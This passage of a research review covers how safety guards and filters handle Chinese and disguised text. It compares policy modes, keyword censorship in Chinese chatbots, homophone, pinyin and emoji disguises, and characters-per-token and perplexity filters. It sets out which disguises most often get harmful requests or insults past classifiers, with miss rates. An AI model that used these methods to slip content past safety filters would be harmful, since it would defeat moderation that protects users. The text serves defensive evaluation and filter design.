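How a guard treats borderline text can affect its score more than the language does. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. Strict mode, which the tables above use, counts this text as unsafe, while loose mode counts it as safe. On RTP-LX, switching the same 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose mode lowers its F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, from 90.6 to 62.4 in Chinese, and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The gap between English and Chinese grows from 1.5 points to 12.4. The model apparently labels more of the toxic text "controversial" when it isn't in English, so someone who saw only the loose scores could easily conclude that it can't read the other languages well.

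(The Qwen Team's own averages use whichever mode scored higher on each test. An operator would have to choose a mode before knowing the results.)

Policy matters most in PolST, a Chinese test set on political topics that the Qwen Team built for its own use. It has 1,412 prompts, of which 862 count as harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy covers the deliberate spread of false information about governments, historical events and public figures.

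| Guard | F1 on PolST prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 48.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 17.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 13.0 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 5.7 |

Flagging all 1,412 prompts would catch every harmful one and be correct 61% of the time, giving an F1 of about 76. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 19.8 means it flagged at most 18% of the harmful prompts. But it scored 70.3 on the Chinese version of WildGuardTest, so it can read a fair amount of Chinese. The most likely reason for the low score is that it follows a different policy.

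Whether this is a weakness depends on the operator. A company that must follow Chinese rules would find Llama Guard 3 almost useless for these topics, while other companies might prefer a guard that doesn't flag them. Translating PolST into English would be a simple way to check the explanation, though the Qwen Team doesn't report doing so. If Llama Guard 3 still scored about 20, the cause would have to be the policy or the topic, not the language.

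These averages also combine the effects of policy and language. Llama Guard 3 averages 45.6 over three Chinese prompt sets and 79.4 over seven English ones. Excluding PolST, it averages 58.5 on the two remaining Chinese sets and 65.1 on their English versions, so most of the apparent 34-point gap comes from using different tests.

### Keyword filters in Chinese chatbots

The oldest way to filter text without spaces is to search it for forbidden strings. The program checks whether the characters of a listed term occur next to each other, so it doesn't have to divide the text into words. This works equally well in Chinese and English.

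Searching Chinese text for a term without first splitting the text into words can produce false matches. A filter that searches for 市长 (mayor) will find it in 南京市长江大桥 (Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge), where the two characters belong to different words. An English filter can similarly find "ham" in "Birmingham", but it can avoid this by requiring a space or punctuation mark on each side of the word. A Chinese filter can't check for word boundaries this way unless it segments the text first.

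Requiring two terms makes such accidental matches rarer. For example, a rule that matches only when both 市长 and 贪污 (embezzlement) appear wouldn't flag a tourist's question about the bridge. It would still flag an article about embezzlement during the bridge's construction, and it couldn't distinguish an accusation against a mayor from a report that a court had cleared him.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how five chatbot services block text. With the help of three experts, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each one to every service five times in March 2025. They could usually distinguish a block by a separate filter from a refusal by the language model by examining the network traffic. The table gives the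 number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five services blocked more questions in Chinese than in English, so these filters are not weaker in a script without spaces. Like the PolST results, this difference mainly reflects what the operators want to block. The filters on users' questions were also very consistent. Qwen's blocked 33 questions, counting each language separately, and blocked each one all five times. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at this stage contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself.

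The lists evidently differ by language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese at this stage, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked the English versions of two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but usually answered both in Chinese. The questions had the same meaning in both languages, so neither spaces nor a shortage of Chinese text can explain the difference.

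Filters on the answers were much less consistent, because a language model words its answer differently each time. Only 29 of the 349 questions blocked at this stage, counted across services and languages, were blocked in all five attempts. These filters can also give little weight to context. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping and described his office, but the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. A guard that assessed the meaning would presumably allow the answer, unless its policy was to avoid the subject altogether.

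The study can't show how often these filters block harmless text, because all 80 questions were chosen to be sensitive. It also describes the services as of early 2025, and Ablove and colleagues note that all the services change frequently. Still, the results show that a filter can be strict with Chinese text without being able to interpret it.

### Testing the spaces alone

The evidence suggests that missing spaces are not the main reason for weak guards. Guards with enough Chinese training perform almost as well on translated tests, some languages with spaces do far worse than Chinese, and much of the largest gap disappears once the policies match. Training data better explains most of what remains, although it doesn't fit every language. Ambiguous word boundaries may still have a small effect that these comparisons couldn't detect.

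Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using language models' own refusals instead of guards. They collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts from 61 model configurations. For each model, prompt and language, they describe the probability of a safe answer as

*P*(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

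Here σ is the logistic function, *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The term *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The term *α* measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 3, *β* is 1 and *δ* is zero. In English, where *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. If *γ* is 0.5 for Thai, the probability falls to 0.82. If the prompt is also unusually difficult in Thai, with a *τ* of 1, it falls to 0.62.

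A mistranslated prompt or one that depends on local culture should have a high *τ*. Zhang and colleagues found severe mistranslations this way, though translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. They also found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. But the method can't isolate the effect of missing spaces, because missing spaces and a shortage of Thai training text would both make the whole language harder, and the model has no separate term for each.

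Prompt Guard 2 comes closer to a direct test because its tokenizer deletes the spaces from English text. Its good results in English show that a classifier trained on text without spaces can work very well. But Meta made other changes at the same time and published no version that kept the spaces, so the results don't isolate the effect of deleting them.

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of spacing alone. A suitable experiment would need four small classifiers, two for English and two for Chinese. In each language, one would be trained on text with spaces between words and the other on the same text without them. Removing the spaces from English is trivial. For Chinese, a good word segmenter could add them to the training text, and people could check the word boundaries in the test prompts. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the network, the amount of text, the labels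 and the tokenizer's training method.

Researchers would have to train the models from scratch, because existing models have learned from Chinese without spaces and English with them. Changing the spacing only afterwards would mostly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar text. If missing spaces weaken a guard, the version without them should do worse in both languages at the same false positive rate. The test should also include phrases like the one about the Nanjing bridge, where moving a word boundary changes the meaning, because the effect could be large for those phrases but not show up in the average.

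Detecting a small effect would take many prompts. With MultiJail's 315 prompts per language, a detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.6 points, which would be small enough to detect a loss of one or two points.

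## Chinese abuse disguised by sound, symbol and emoji

Chinese script has several other ways to write the same word, so a writer can get an insult past a filter without altering the boundaries between words. Many Chinese internet users know these alternatives well because they also use them for jokes and shorthand.

### What the script offers

Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tones, but several thousand characters in everyday use, so most characters sound like many others. For example, 理解 (to understand) and 李姐 (Sister Li) are both pronounced *lǐjiě*. 我不李姐 literally reads "I not Sister Li", but Chinese readers recognise it as a playful way to write "I don't understand".

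This disguise is harder for a filter to catch than "l0ttery", which it can learn as a sign of spam. 李 and 姐 are common characters, and a filter that treated them as a warning sign would flag messages about women called Li. The model receives familiar tokens that normally mean something else, and cleaning the text doesn't help because the characters are neither invisible nor from another script.

People can also write the sound in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, either in full ("lijie") or as initials ("lj"). Digits can represent sounds too. People end chats with 88 because it is read *bābā*, which is close to "bye-bye". Many characters consist of smaller ones, so a writer can split 树 (tree) into 木又寸, and the reader can recombine them by eye. Emoji can represent a word's meaning or its sound.

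### Sentences disguised by a program

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark for these disguises from a collection of labelled Chinese social media posts. They combined 2,293 offensive sentences containing words from a list of insults with 2,289 inoffensive sentences that contained the same words where possible, so that a model couldn't do well just by spotting them. A program made one copy of the set with homophones and another with emoji, replacing about 30% of the characters. If no emoji had the right meaning, the program used one whose name sounded similar.

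The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences. Random guessing would score about 0.5. For the language models, the table shows results with Chinese instructions. COLDetector is a small classifier trained on COLD, another Chinese dataset. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the next three models on the same data.

| Model | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
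|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Every model did worse on the disguised sentences, but by less than one might expect. The program that disguised them chose words from general dictionaries, so it sometimes left the insults unchanged. In one emoji example, GPT-4o had an easy task because the most offensive words were still there. Scores on the original sentences were also low, which left less room for them to fall.

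### Eight disguises compared

A year later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, targeted the insults directly. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words in 2,533 sentences, and four people checked its choices and found 98.6% correct. A program then disguised those words in eight ways, based on shape, sound or meaning. The checkers rated the results' readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything below 3, which left 20,087 disguised texts.

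The detection rates below are averages over the nine language models tested, again with instructions in Chinese. The examples are harmless substitutes for the insults in the test.

| Disguise | Example | Readability | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.2% |
| Traditional characters | 乐 (happy) → 樂 | 4.5 | 89.7% |
| Full pinyin | 大人 (adult) → da ren | 4.4 | 79.4% |
| Shuffled characters | 海上 (at sea) → 上海 (Shanghai) | 3.8 | 77.5% |
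| Emoji | 咖啡 (coffee) → ☕ | 3.9 | 73.6% |
| Split characters | 树 (tree) → 木又寸 | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Similar-looking characters | 池 (pond) → 也 | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 (birthday) → sr | 3.5 | 56.5% |
| Homophones | 理解 (understand) → 李姐 | 4.2 | 51.3% |

Homophones were the most effective disguise because they were the hardest for the models to detect and still easy for people to read. The models missed pinyin initials almost as often, but people found these harder to read, since an abbreviation like "sr" could stand for many words.

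Qwen-turbo flagged 68.1% of the homophone texts and DeepSeek-V3 only 39.0%, and models developed in China had no clear advantage over American ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in English whether the Chinese text was toxic, its detection rate on undisguised text fell only from 81.3% to 77.3%, but its average on disguised text fell from 72.6% to 44.3%. An operator who used English instructions and tested a filter only on undisguised Chinese would see little of this drop.

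### Real comments

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, object that programs produce simpler disguises than people do. For their benchmark, PCR-ToxiCN, they collected 500 public comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network known in English as RedNote. Every comment replaces a word with something that sounds like it. Half are offensive and half, including the joke about Sister Li, are innocent.

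Of the seven models they tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini performed best, detecting 54.4% of the offensive comments and flagging 7.6% of the innocent ones. GPT-4o detected 43.6% and flagged 2.4%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made them perform worse, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 37.2%. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o analysed the literal sentence, reported no homophones and labelled the comment harmless.

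Disguises that replaced characters with other characters were by far the hardest. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on these, compared with 0.891 when users wrote Latin letters instead. It scored 0.741 on digits and 0.875 on mixed forms, but those two categories together had only 61 comments.

These results suggest that synthetic tests understate the problem, although probably not by much. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over both classes, was 0.727 on ToxiCloakCN's homophones and is 0.683 on the real RedNote comments when calculated the same way. The best F1 on RedNote, 0.672, is for offensive text only, so it isn't directly comparable with those scores. GPT-4o also detected 49.0% of the homophone texts made by Yang and colleagues' program, compared with 43.6% on RedNote.

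A synthetic test could overstate or understate how well a model detects real disguises. Real disguises can be harder to detect because programs usually choose characters with exactly the same pinyin, while people also use approximate matches and often choose them so that the whole sentence reads naturally, like the one about the building. But real disguises can also be easier, because people repeat popular ones that a model may have learned from its training text, while a program can produce a substitution that nobody has used. The RedNote comments may also be harder than typical abuse, because comments that were still public had presumably got past the site's own moderation.

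The RedNote benchmark doesn't include undisguised versions of its comments, so it can't show how much of the failure the disguise caused. Some comments might be difficult even with the original words restored.

### Disguised requests to chatbots

A disguised request helps the person asking only if the chatbot still understands it. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested how ten small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, responded to disguised harmful requests. The benchmark has about 150 prompts in each of six areas of harm, and its disguises are pinyin, homophones and variant characters, symbols and emoji, and zero-width characters.

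Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 76% of the disguised prompts about adult content, twice its rate for the same prompts in plain Chinese. Across the six areas, its rate of unsafe answers rose by an average of 48% relative to the plain prompts, while Hunyuan-7B's fell by an average of 7%. Qwen3-8B was the safer model on plain prompts, but on disguised prompts the rates were about 35% for Qwen3-8B and about 36% for Hunyuan-7B.

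Zhou and colleagues also tested 250 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. Their combined error scores imply that Qwen3-8B refused about 16% of these and MiniCPM4-0.5B refused roughly three quarters. Even so, MiniCPM4-0.5B gave unsafe answers to 39% of the harmful prompts. The refusal figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper doesn't clearly explain how its judge identified refusals.

The judge was Qwen3Guard, which has the same developer as Qwen3-8B and may itself misread disguised prompts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) audits seven automated safety judges on Chinese questions and answers, some rewritten to disguise the risk. It finds substantial trade-offs between catching unsafe answers and passing safe ones, so another judge might have given quite different CSSBench figures.

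For *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) had a native speaker write 1,897 prompts by hand, based on disguises seen in Chinese online communities. Their benchmark, ChiSafe-PAS, covers self-harm and violence, drugs and illicit trade, fraud, and satire. For 1,544 of the prompts, annotators marked whether a model should refuse, answer, or respond supportively without engaging with the harmful part. The third label is useful when someone is in distress and needs support rather than a refusal or instructions.

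The paper reports no model scores on its benchmark. The benchmark's labels also depend heavily on the topic. All 501 prompts about drugs and illicit trade call for a refusal, so a model that refused every prompt mentioning a drug would get a perfect score on them.

The disguises are more varied than in the other benchmarks. Only 82 of the 480 classified prompts on self-harm and violence used pinyin, emoji, homophones, misspellings or lookalike characters, while 103 presented the request as curiosity or research and 46 used slang. One person wrote the prompts, so these counts don't show what is common online. Even so, a filter could undo every substitution and miss a politely worded request.

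### Restoring the original words

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes restoring disguised insults before classifying the text. Its method, C2TU, needs no training. It starts with a list of insults in their normal spelling and a graph that links characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones. The graph also links sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as *n* and *l*, or *sh* and *s*. If a character has several pronunciations, the graph links it to another character when any one of them matches.

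The program first compares every string of characters in the message with every insult of the same length. If the graph links each character to the one in the same position in the insult, the string becomes a candidate. Like the keyword filters in Chinese chatbots, the program doesn't need to know where words begin and end.

For a harmless example, suppose that 理解 is on the list. The program then finds 李姐 in both "I not Sister Li" and "Sister Li is here", but only the first is a disguise. To distinguish them, a language model calculates the probability of the whole sentence with and without the replacement. The program restores a word only if

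log *P*(restored sentence) − log *P*(original sentence) > 0

With invented probabilities, the two cases look like this.

| Original | Restored | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 我不李姐 (I not Sister Li): 1 in 10 billion | 我不理解 (I don't understand): 1 in 1 million | Restore |
| 李姐来了 (Sister Li is here): 1 in 100 million | 理解来了 (Understand is here): 1 in 10 billion | Leave |

Most language models predict text from left to right, so the probability they give a word depends only on the text before it. In the second sentence, everything that could settle the question comes after the name. Comparing whole sentences takes this later text into account. A version that needs less compute uses BERT, a small model that hides each character in turn and predicts it from the text on both sides.

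If there are several candidates, C2TU restores the one that raises the probability most, then recalculates the rest, because each restored word makes the context clearer. Lee and Ng's program for spam worked similarly but also estimated how likely each disguise was, whereas C2TU treats all linked characters alike.

The language model's check is essential. The table shows results on ToxiCloakCN's homophones. Precision is the share of the program's changes that were right, and recall is the share of disguised characters it restored correctly.

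| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Restore every candidate | 9.7% | 77.8% |
| Check with BERT | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| Check with a language model | 90.4% | 64.1% |

For whole sentences, C2TU had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 41.3 for the best existing spelling corrector and 16.0 for GPT-4o when asked to correct the text. Three evaluators checked 200 of its sentences and found no disguise left in 89% of them. Replacing the sound graph with one for similar-looking characters also worked well. Newer language models were not necessarily better at the check. Qwen3.5-7B scored 66.7, below the older Baichuan2-7B that Ma and colleagues normally use.

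These are strong results, but the test favours the method. Ma and colleagues disguised words from particular lists of insults and then gave C2TU cleaned versions of those lists, which contained nearly every word it had to find. On a real site it would miss any insult that wasn't on its list, and it can't handle split characters or emoji. They also measured how well it restores words but not how much this improves a toxicity classifier.

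### Giving the model the pronunciation

A simpler remedy is to add the pinyin to the prompt, so that a model can compare the sound with the characters. When Xiao and colleagues tested this with Chinese instructions, GPT-4o's macro F1 on the homophone sentences rose from 0.727 to 0.741, while the scores of the three smaller language models fell by between 0.018 and 0.028. The GPT-4o result contradicts their conclusion that adding pinyin made every model worse.

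Guo and colleagues found a larger benefit on real comments. With pinyin, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more innocent ones. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more and wrongly flagged two more. This is a good improvement for such a simple change, but their claim that it recovers "much of the lost accuracy" overstates the gain, since GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments. Pinyin probably helps only if a model already knows it well, which would explain why the smaller models in the earlier test didn't benefit.

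### Innocent wordplay read as abuse

Without its final check, C2TU would rewrite nearly one in five characters that nobody had disguised. For example, its loose matching of sounds links 干净 (clean) to a word for an internet troll. The check reduces these errors to about one character in 500. Even so, Ma and colleagues say any site that uses the method should have a person review everything it flags.

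Training can cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, which raised its detection of split characters from 59.0% to 98.1% and of pinyin initials from 50.5% to 98.6%. But the share of harmless texts it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 30.6%, and was still 31.3% after training on 40 examples.

The model hadn't learned to decode the disguises. When people checked its explanations, they found that it had misinterpreted 74% of the texts with split characters and 63% of those with pinyin initials. It also flagged an emoji-decorated comment that admired someone for running five kilometres every day and joked that the writer's own legs would break. It had probably learned to treat unusual writing as a sign of abuse, which doesn't work well on sites where people write that way for fun.

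Putting ten examples of each disguise in the prompt instead was much safer. GPT-4o-mini then detected 87.1% of the split characters and 92.5% of the initials, and flagged only 4.0% of harmless texts. Those harmless texts came from the original collection, without added disguises. The model may do worse on harmless comments that use the same disguises, because it still misread most of the disguised text in the checks. The innocent half of the RedNote benchmark would test this better.

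### Sound and shape compared with missing spaces

Most of the difficulty in these tests comes from sound and shape. The homophone texts have the same number of characters and the same spacing as the originals, yet average detection fell by 35 percentage points. Traditional characters also change what the tokenizer receives, but they didn't reduce detection, probably because 樂 and 乐 are the same word and models have learned both. Detection seems to suffer mainly when the new characters suggest a different word. Splitting and shuffling characters can disturb word boundaries, but they reduced detection by only 17 and 9 points, and part of that drop must come from the changed characters or their order.

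Missing spaces can still make a homophone more effective. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost alike, but in English the spaces show which one the writer means. In the RedNote comment about the building, the insult starts with the last character of "building" and ends with the first character of "sheltered from the wind". Because Chinese has no spaces, both readings remain available. With spaces, the writer would have to separate out either the innocent words, which would hide the insult from some readers, or the insult, which would look odd to a filter. None of these benchmarks counts how often insults cross word boundaries like this, but C2TU could find such an insult as easily as any other on its list, because it ignores those boundaries.

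## Counting characters per token and training on disguised text

C2TU needs a list of insults, and cleaning Unicode needs a list of lookalike letters. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that needs neither. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. BPE tokenizers keep most ordinary English words whole but split disguised words into several shorter pieces, so disguised text has fewer characters per token.

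### The ratio for one sentence

*How LLMs read* (2026), an online guide to tokenizers from the University of New Mexico, uses the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." as an example. It has 52 characters, including spaces. The tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both split it into 13 tokens, one for each word or punctuation mark, and store each space with the word after it. This gives an average of 4.0 characters per token.

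Now suppose someone puts a single space between all the letters, as in "f r e e l o t t e r y". The sentence then has 83 characters, made up of 42 letters and punctuation marks and 41 spaces. Each letter should form one token with the space before it, so there are 42 tokens and the ratio falls to 2.0. Any English text spaced this way will have a ratio of about 2.

Zychlinski and Kainan's best thresholds are 2.69 for the Qwen 3 tokenizer, 2.71 for Llama 3.2, 2.81 for Gemma 3 and 2.92 for GPT-4o, which shares its tokenizer with GPT-5. The sentence therefore passes when intact and fails when its letters are spaced out. This is only a calculation, though, because their test did not include spaced-out letters.

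### The test on 120,000 prompts

Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and disguised each one in five ways: reversing the text, moving each letter three places along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), replacing letters with similar-looking digits, encoding the prompt in Base64, and encoding it in binary. A 613-character extract from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech takes 128 tokens normally and 294 in the Caesar cipher, so the number of characters per token drops from 4.8 to 2.1.

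The filter was 99.1% to 99.7% accurate on reversed text, depending on the tokenizer, and 99.4% to 99.8% accurate on each of the other four disguises. Reversed text was probably a little harder because it still contains many common pairs of letters.

These accuracies also give a rough idea of the false positive rate. Each test paired the ordinary prompts with an equal number of disguised ones. For each tokenizer, the accuracy was identical on the four disguises other than reversal, which suggests that the filter caught nearly all the disguised prompts and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, an accuracy of 99.6% means it flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. Across the four tokenizers, the false positive rate ranges from 0.4% to 1.2%. At 0.8%, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 8,000 false alarms.

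Zychlinski and Kainan describe no separate test set, so they apparently chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing. This matters little because there was only one number to choose and so much data. A bigger problem is that nearly 60% of the prompts came from two collections, one about the video game Dota 2 and one about a globe-shaped display for science museums. Real users also paste in error messages, tables and addresses.

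### Disguise mixed with plain text

An attacker may disguise only a few words. If the attacker adds spaces only inside "ticket", the sentence about Tokyo has 57 characters and 18 tokens. The ratio is 3.2, so the filter passes it.

Zychlinski and Kainan slide a window of five tokens along the text and calculate the ratio of characters to tokens inside it. A window that covers the first five letters of "t i c k e t" contains ten characters, so its ratio is 2.0. In the undisguised sentence, no window has a ratio below 3.6. They justify the small window by reporting that the filter works on texts as short as about three tokens.

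The paper shows one example of the sliding window and gives no error rates, and the window's false positive rate could be much higher than the basic filter's. A question that ends "is it A, B, C or D?" contains a window with three letters and two commas, which averages 1.6 characters per token. Long prompts also give the filter many chances to be wrong. Suppose 1% of five-token stretches in ordinary text fall below the threshold. A 500-token prompt contains 100 non-overlapping stretches, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one triggers the filter is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator could reduce false positives by requiring several consecutive windows to fall below the threshold, but the filter would then miss single disguised words.

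### Ordinary text with a low ratio

Counting characters per token could cause a filter to mistake ordinary code for disguised text. *LoPace* (2026), a paper on compressing prompts, reports 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token for prompts with a lot of code, using GPT-4's tokenizer. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test that tokenizer, but the lower end of the range is close to their thresholds.

Names and typing errors are less of a problem in long texts. The sentence about Tokyo would fall below 2.92 only if it took 18 tokens, five more than normal. A rare surname or a misspelling usually adds one or two tokens, so a single one wouldn't make the sentence fail, but a short message with several could. *Broken-Token* doesn't give separate results for code, names or typing errors.

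Other languages are the largest problem. This table gives the ratio for the same request in five languages, calculated from the University of New Mexico's token counts.

| Language | Characters | Ratio, GPT-4 tokenizer | Ratio, GPT-5 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Russian | 54 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Arabic | 43 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 22 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mandarin | 13 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

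With the newer tokenizer and the threshold of 2.92, the filter would flag polite requests for a train ticket in Arabic, Japanese and Mandarin. The Russian request passes comfortably, but with the older tokenizer it has a lower ratio than spaced-out English. A threshold is therefore valid only for a particular tokenizer and language. The Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee a high ratio either. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a greeting in 20 languages. The Turkish and Vietnamese versions both have 88 characters and 30 tokens, or 2.93 characters per token, barely above the threshold.

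Zychlinski and Kainan found that the ratio did not separate ordinary Chinese and Arabic text from disguised English, so they added a second check. It uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model with very little Chinese in its training data. This tokenizer splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens. Most of these tokens are fragments of a character, and each fragment decodes to at least one placeholder character. When the tokens are decoded separately, the results therefore add up to at least six characters, twice the original length. For English, they always add up to the original length, even if the English is in Base64. A program can compare the two lengths to recognise Chinese or Arabic text and avoid applying the English threshold to it.

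This avoids the false alarms but leaves disguised Chinese and Arabic unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan left the two languages out because they knew of no firm evidence that such attacks succeed. CSSBench has since found that some disguised Chinese requests get unsafe answers from small language models.

A separate threshold for Chinese might not help, because the normal ratio is already close to 1. If each character in the Mandarin sentence takes one token, putting spaces between them gives 25 characters, including spaces, and 13 to 25 tokens, depending on whether the tokenizer joins the spaces to the characters. The ratio would be between 1.0 and 1.9, compared with 1.1 for the original, so spacing out the text could make it look more normal.

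Many people mix languages, so a multilingual service would need to identify the language of each part of a message. It would also need to set a threshold for each language on its own traffic, make exceptions for code, and test with disguises that people use in each language. Where the ratio doesn't separate disguised text from ordinary text, as seems likely for Chinese, the service would need another method.

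### Perplexity filters

An older way to detect strange text is to measure how well a language model can predict it. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

PPL = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40 have a perplexity of 20. The filter flags text above a certain value.

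This works well on attacks in which a program adds a string of apparent gibberish to a prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of such strings have a perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity alone also flags some harmless text, so the earlier study added a second classifier that also uses prompt length.

Perplexity was less useful against the disguises in *Broken-Token*. Zychlinski and Kainan measured it with three small language models, and it did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones until they added the characters-per-token ratio. They show this in graphs but give no error rates for a perplexity filter.

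The reason may be that perplexity is an average over tokens. After "T o k y", the next letter is easy to guess, which lowers the average. Suppose the intact sentence about Tokyo has a perplexity of 20 over its 13 tokens, and the spaced-out version has a perplexity of 8 over its 42. The intact sentence then has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷, and the spaced-out one about 1 in 10³⁸. The spaced-out version is far less probable, but its perplexity is lower because it has more tokens to average over. Bratko's spam filter avoided this problem by comparing the probability of the same text under two models.

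Counting tokens also takes much less computation than measuring perplexity, because the protected language model has to tokenize the prompt anyway, while a perplexity filter has to run a language model. But a filter that needs little computation can still make things worse for users. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) tested several simple filters against a different kind of attack and found that, at strong settings, characters-per-token filtering removed the most but also did the most damage to clean inputs.

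Neither method can detect a harmful request in fluent English. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. Their perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records. The prompts had none of the odd statistics that the filter detects, even though nobody had adapted them to evade it.

### Training a guard on disguised text

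The other main fix is to include disguised text in a guard's training data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard for Russian and English. They altered existing training examples in eight ways and added 38,729 of the altered versions, which made up about 8% of the 464,092 total. They altered both harmful and harmless examples so that the guard would not learn to treat strange writing itself as harmful. GPT-4o-mini had apparently learned to do this when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on disguised Chinese insults.

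The eight changes are random capitals, inserted symbols, replaced symbols, invisible characters, digits for letters, phonetic spelling, Russian in Latin letters, and Russian typed with the keyboard set to English. The last two turn "привет" (hello) into "privet" and "ghbdtn".

The evaluation also used eight changes, five of which were in the training data. It left out invisible characters, digits for letters and phonetic spelling, and added three changes that the guard had not trained on, namely all lower case, all capitals and informal rewriting. Each row of the table covers about 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests.

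| Change | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
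| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The guard missed an average of 11.3% of harmful requests with the five changes it had trained on and 14.1% with the three it hadn't. The second average may overstate how well the guard generalises, because it combines two easy changes with a hard one. Lower case barely disguises a text, and training on random capitals probably helped with the all-capitals test. Informal rewriting was the only change quite unlike those in training, and the guard missed far more requests disguised this way than any other. Informal rewriting may also be harder to detect regardless of training, since it can change the words as well as their spelling.

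The keyboard test results from different versions of the guard give clearer evidence that it learns particular disguises. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the keyboard examples from an early version's training data, the share of harmful requests it missed in the keyboard test rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. Another early version had trained on keyboard examples, but the training program replaced five Russian letters with punctuation marks and the test program left them unchanged. That version missed 67.5%. After Oblakov and colleagues made the two programs agree and rebalanced the training data, the released version missed 12.5%. The versions differed in other ways too, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference, but a guard that had learned the general idea of a wrong keyboard layout should have handled five unchanged letters.

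The benefit of the training looks smaller in comparison with other guards. These are rounded results for the same Russian requests, from a separate run that included all the guards.

| Guard | Missed, plain | Missed, disguised | Harmless requests flagged, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6B) | 5% | 13% | 13% |
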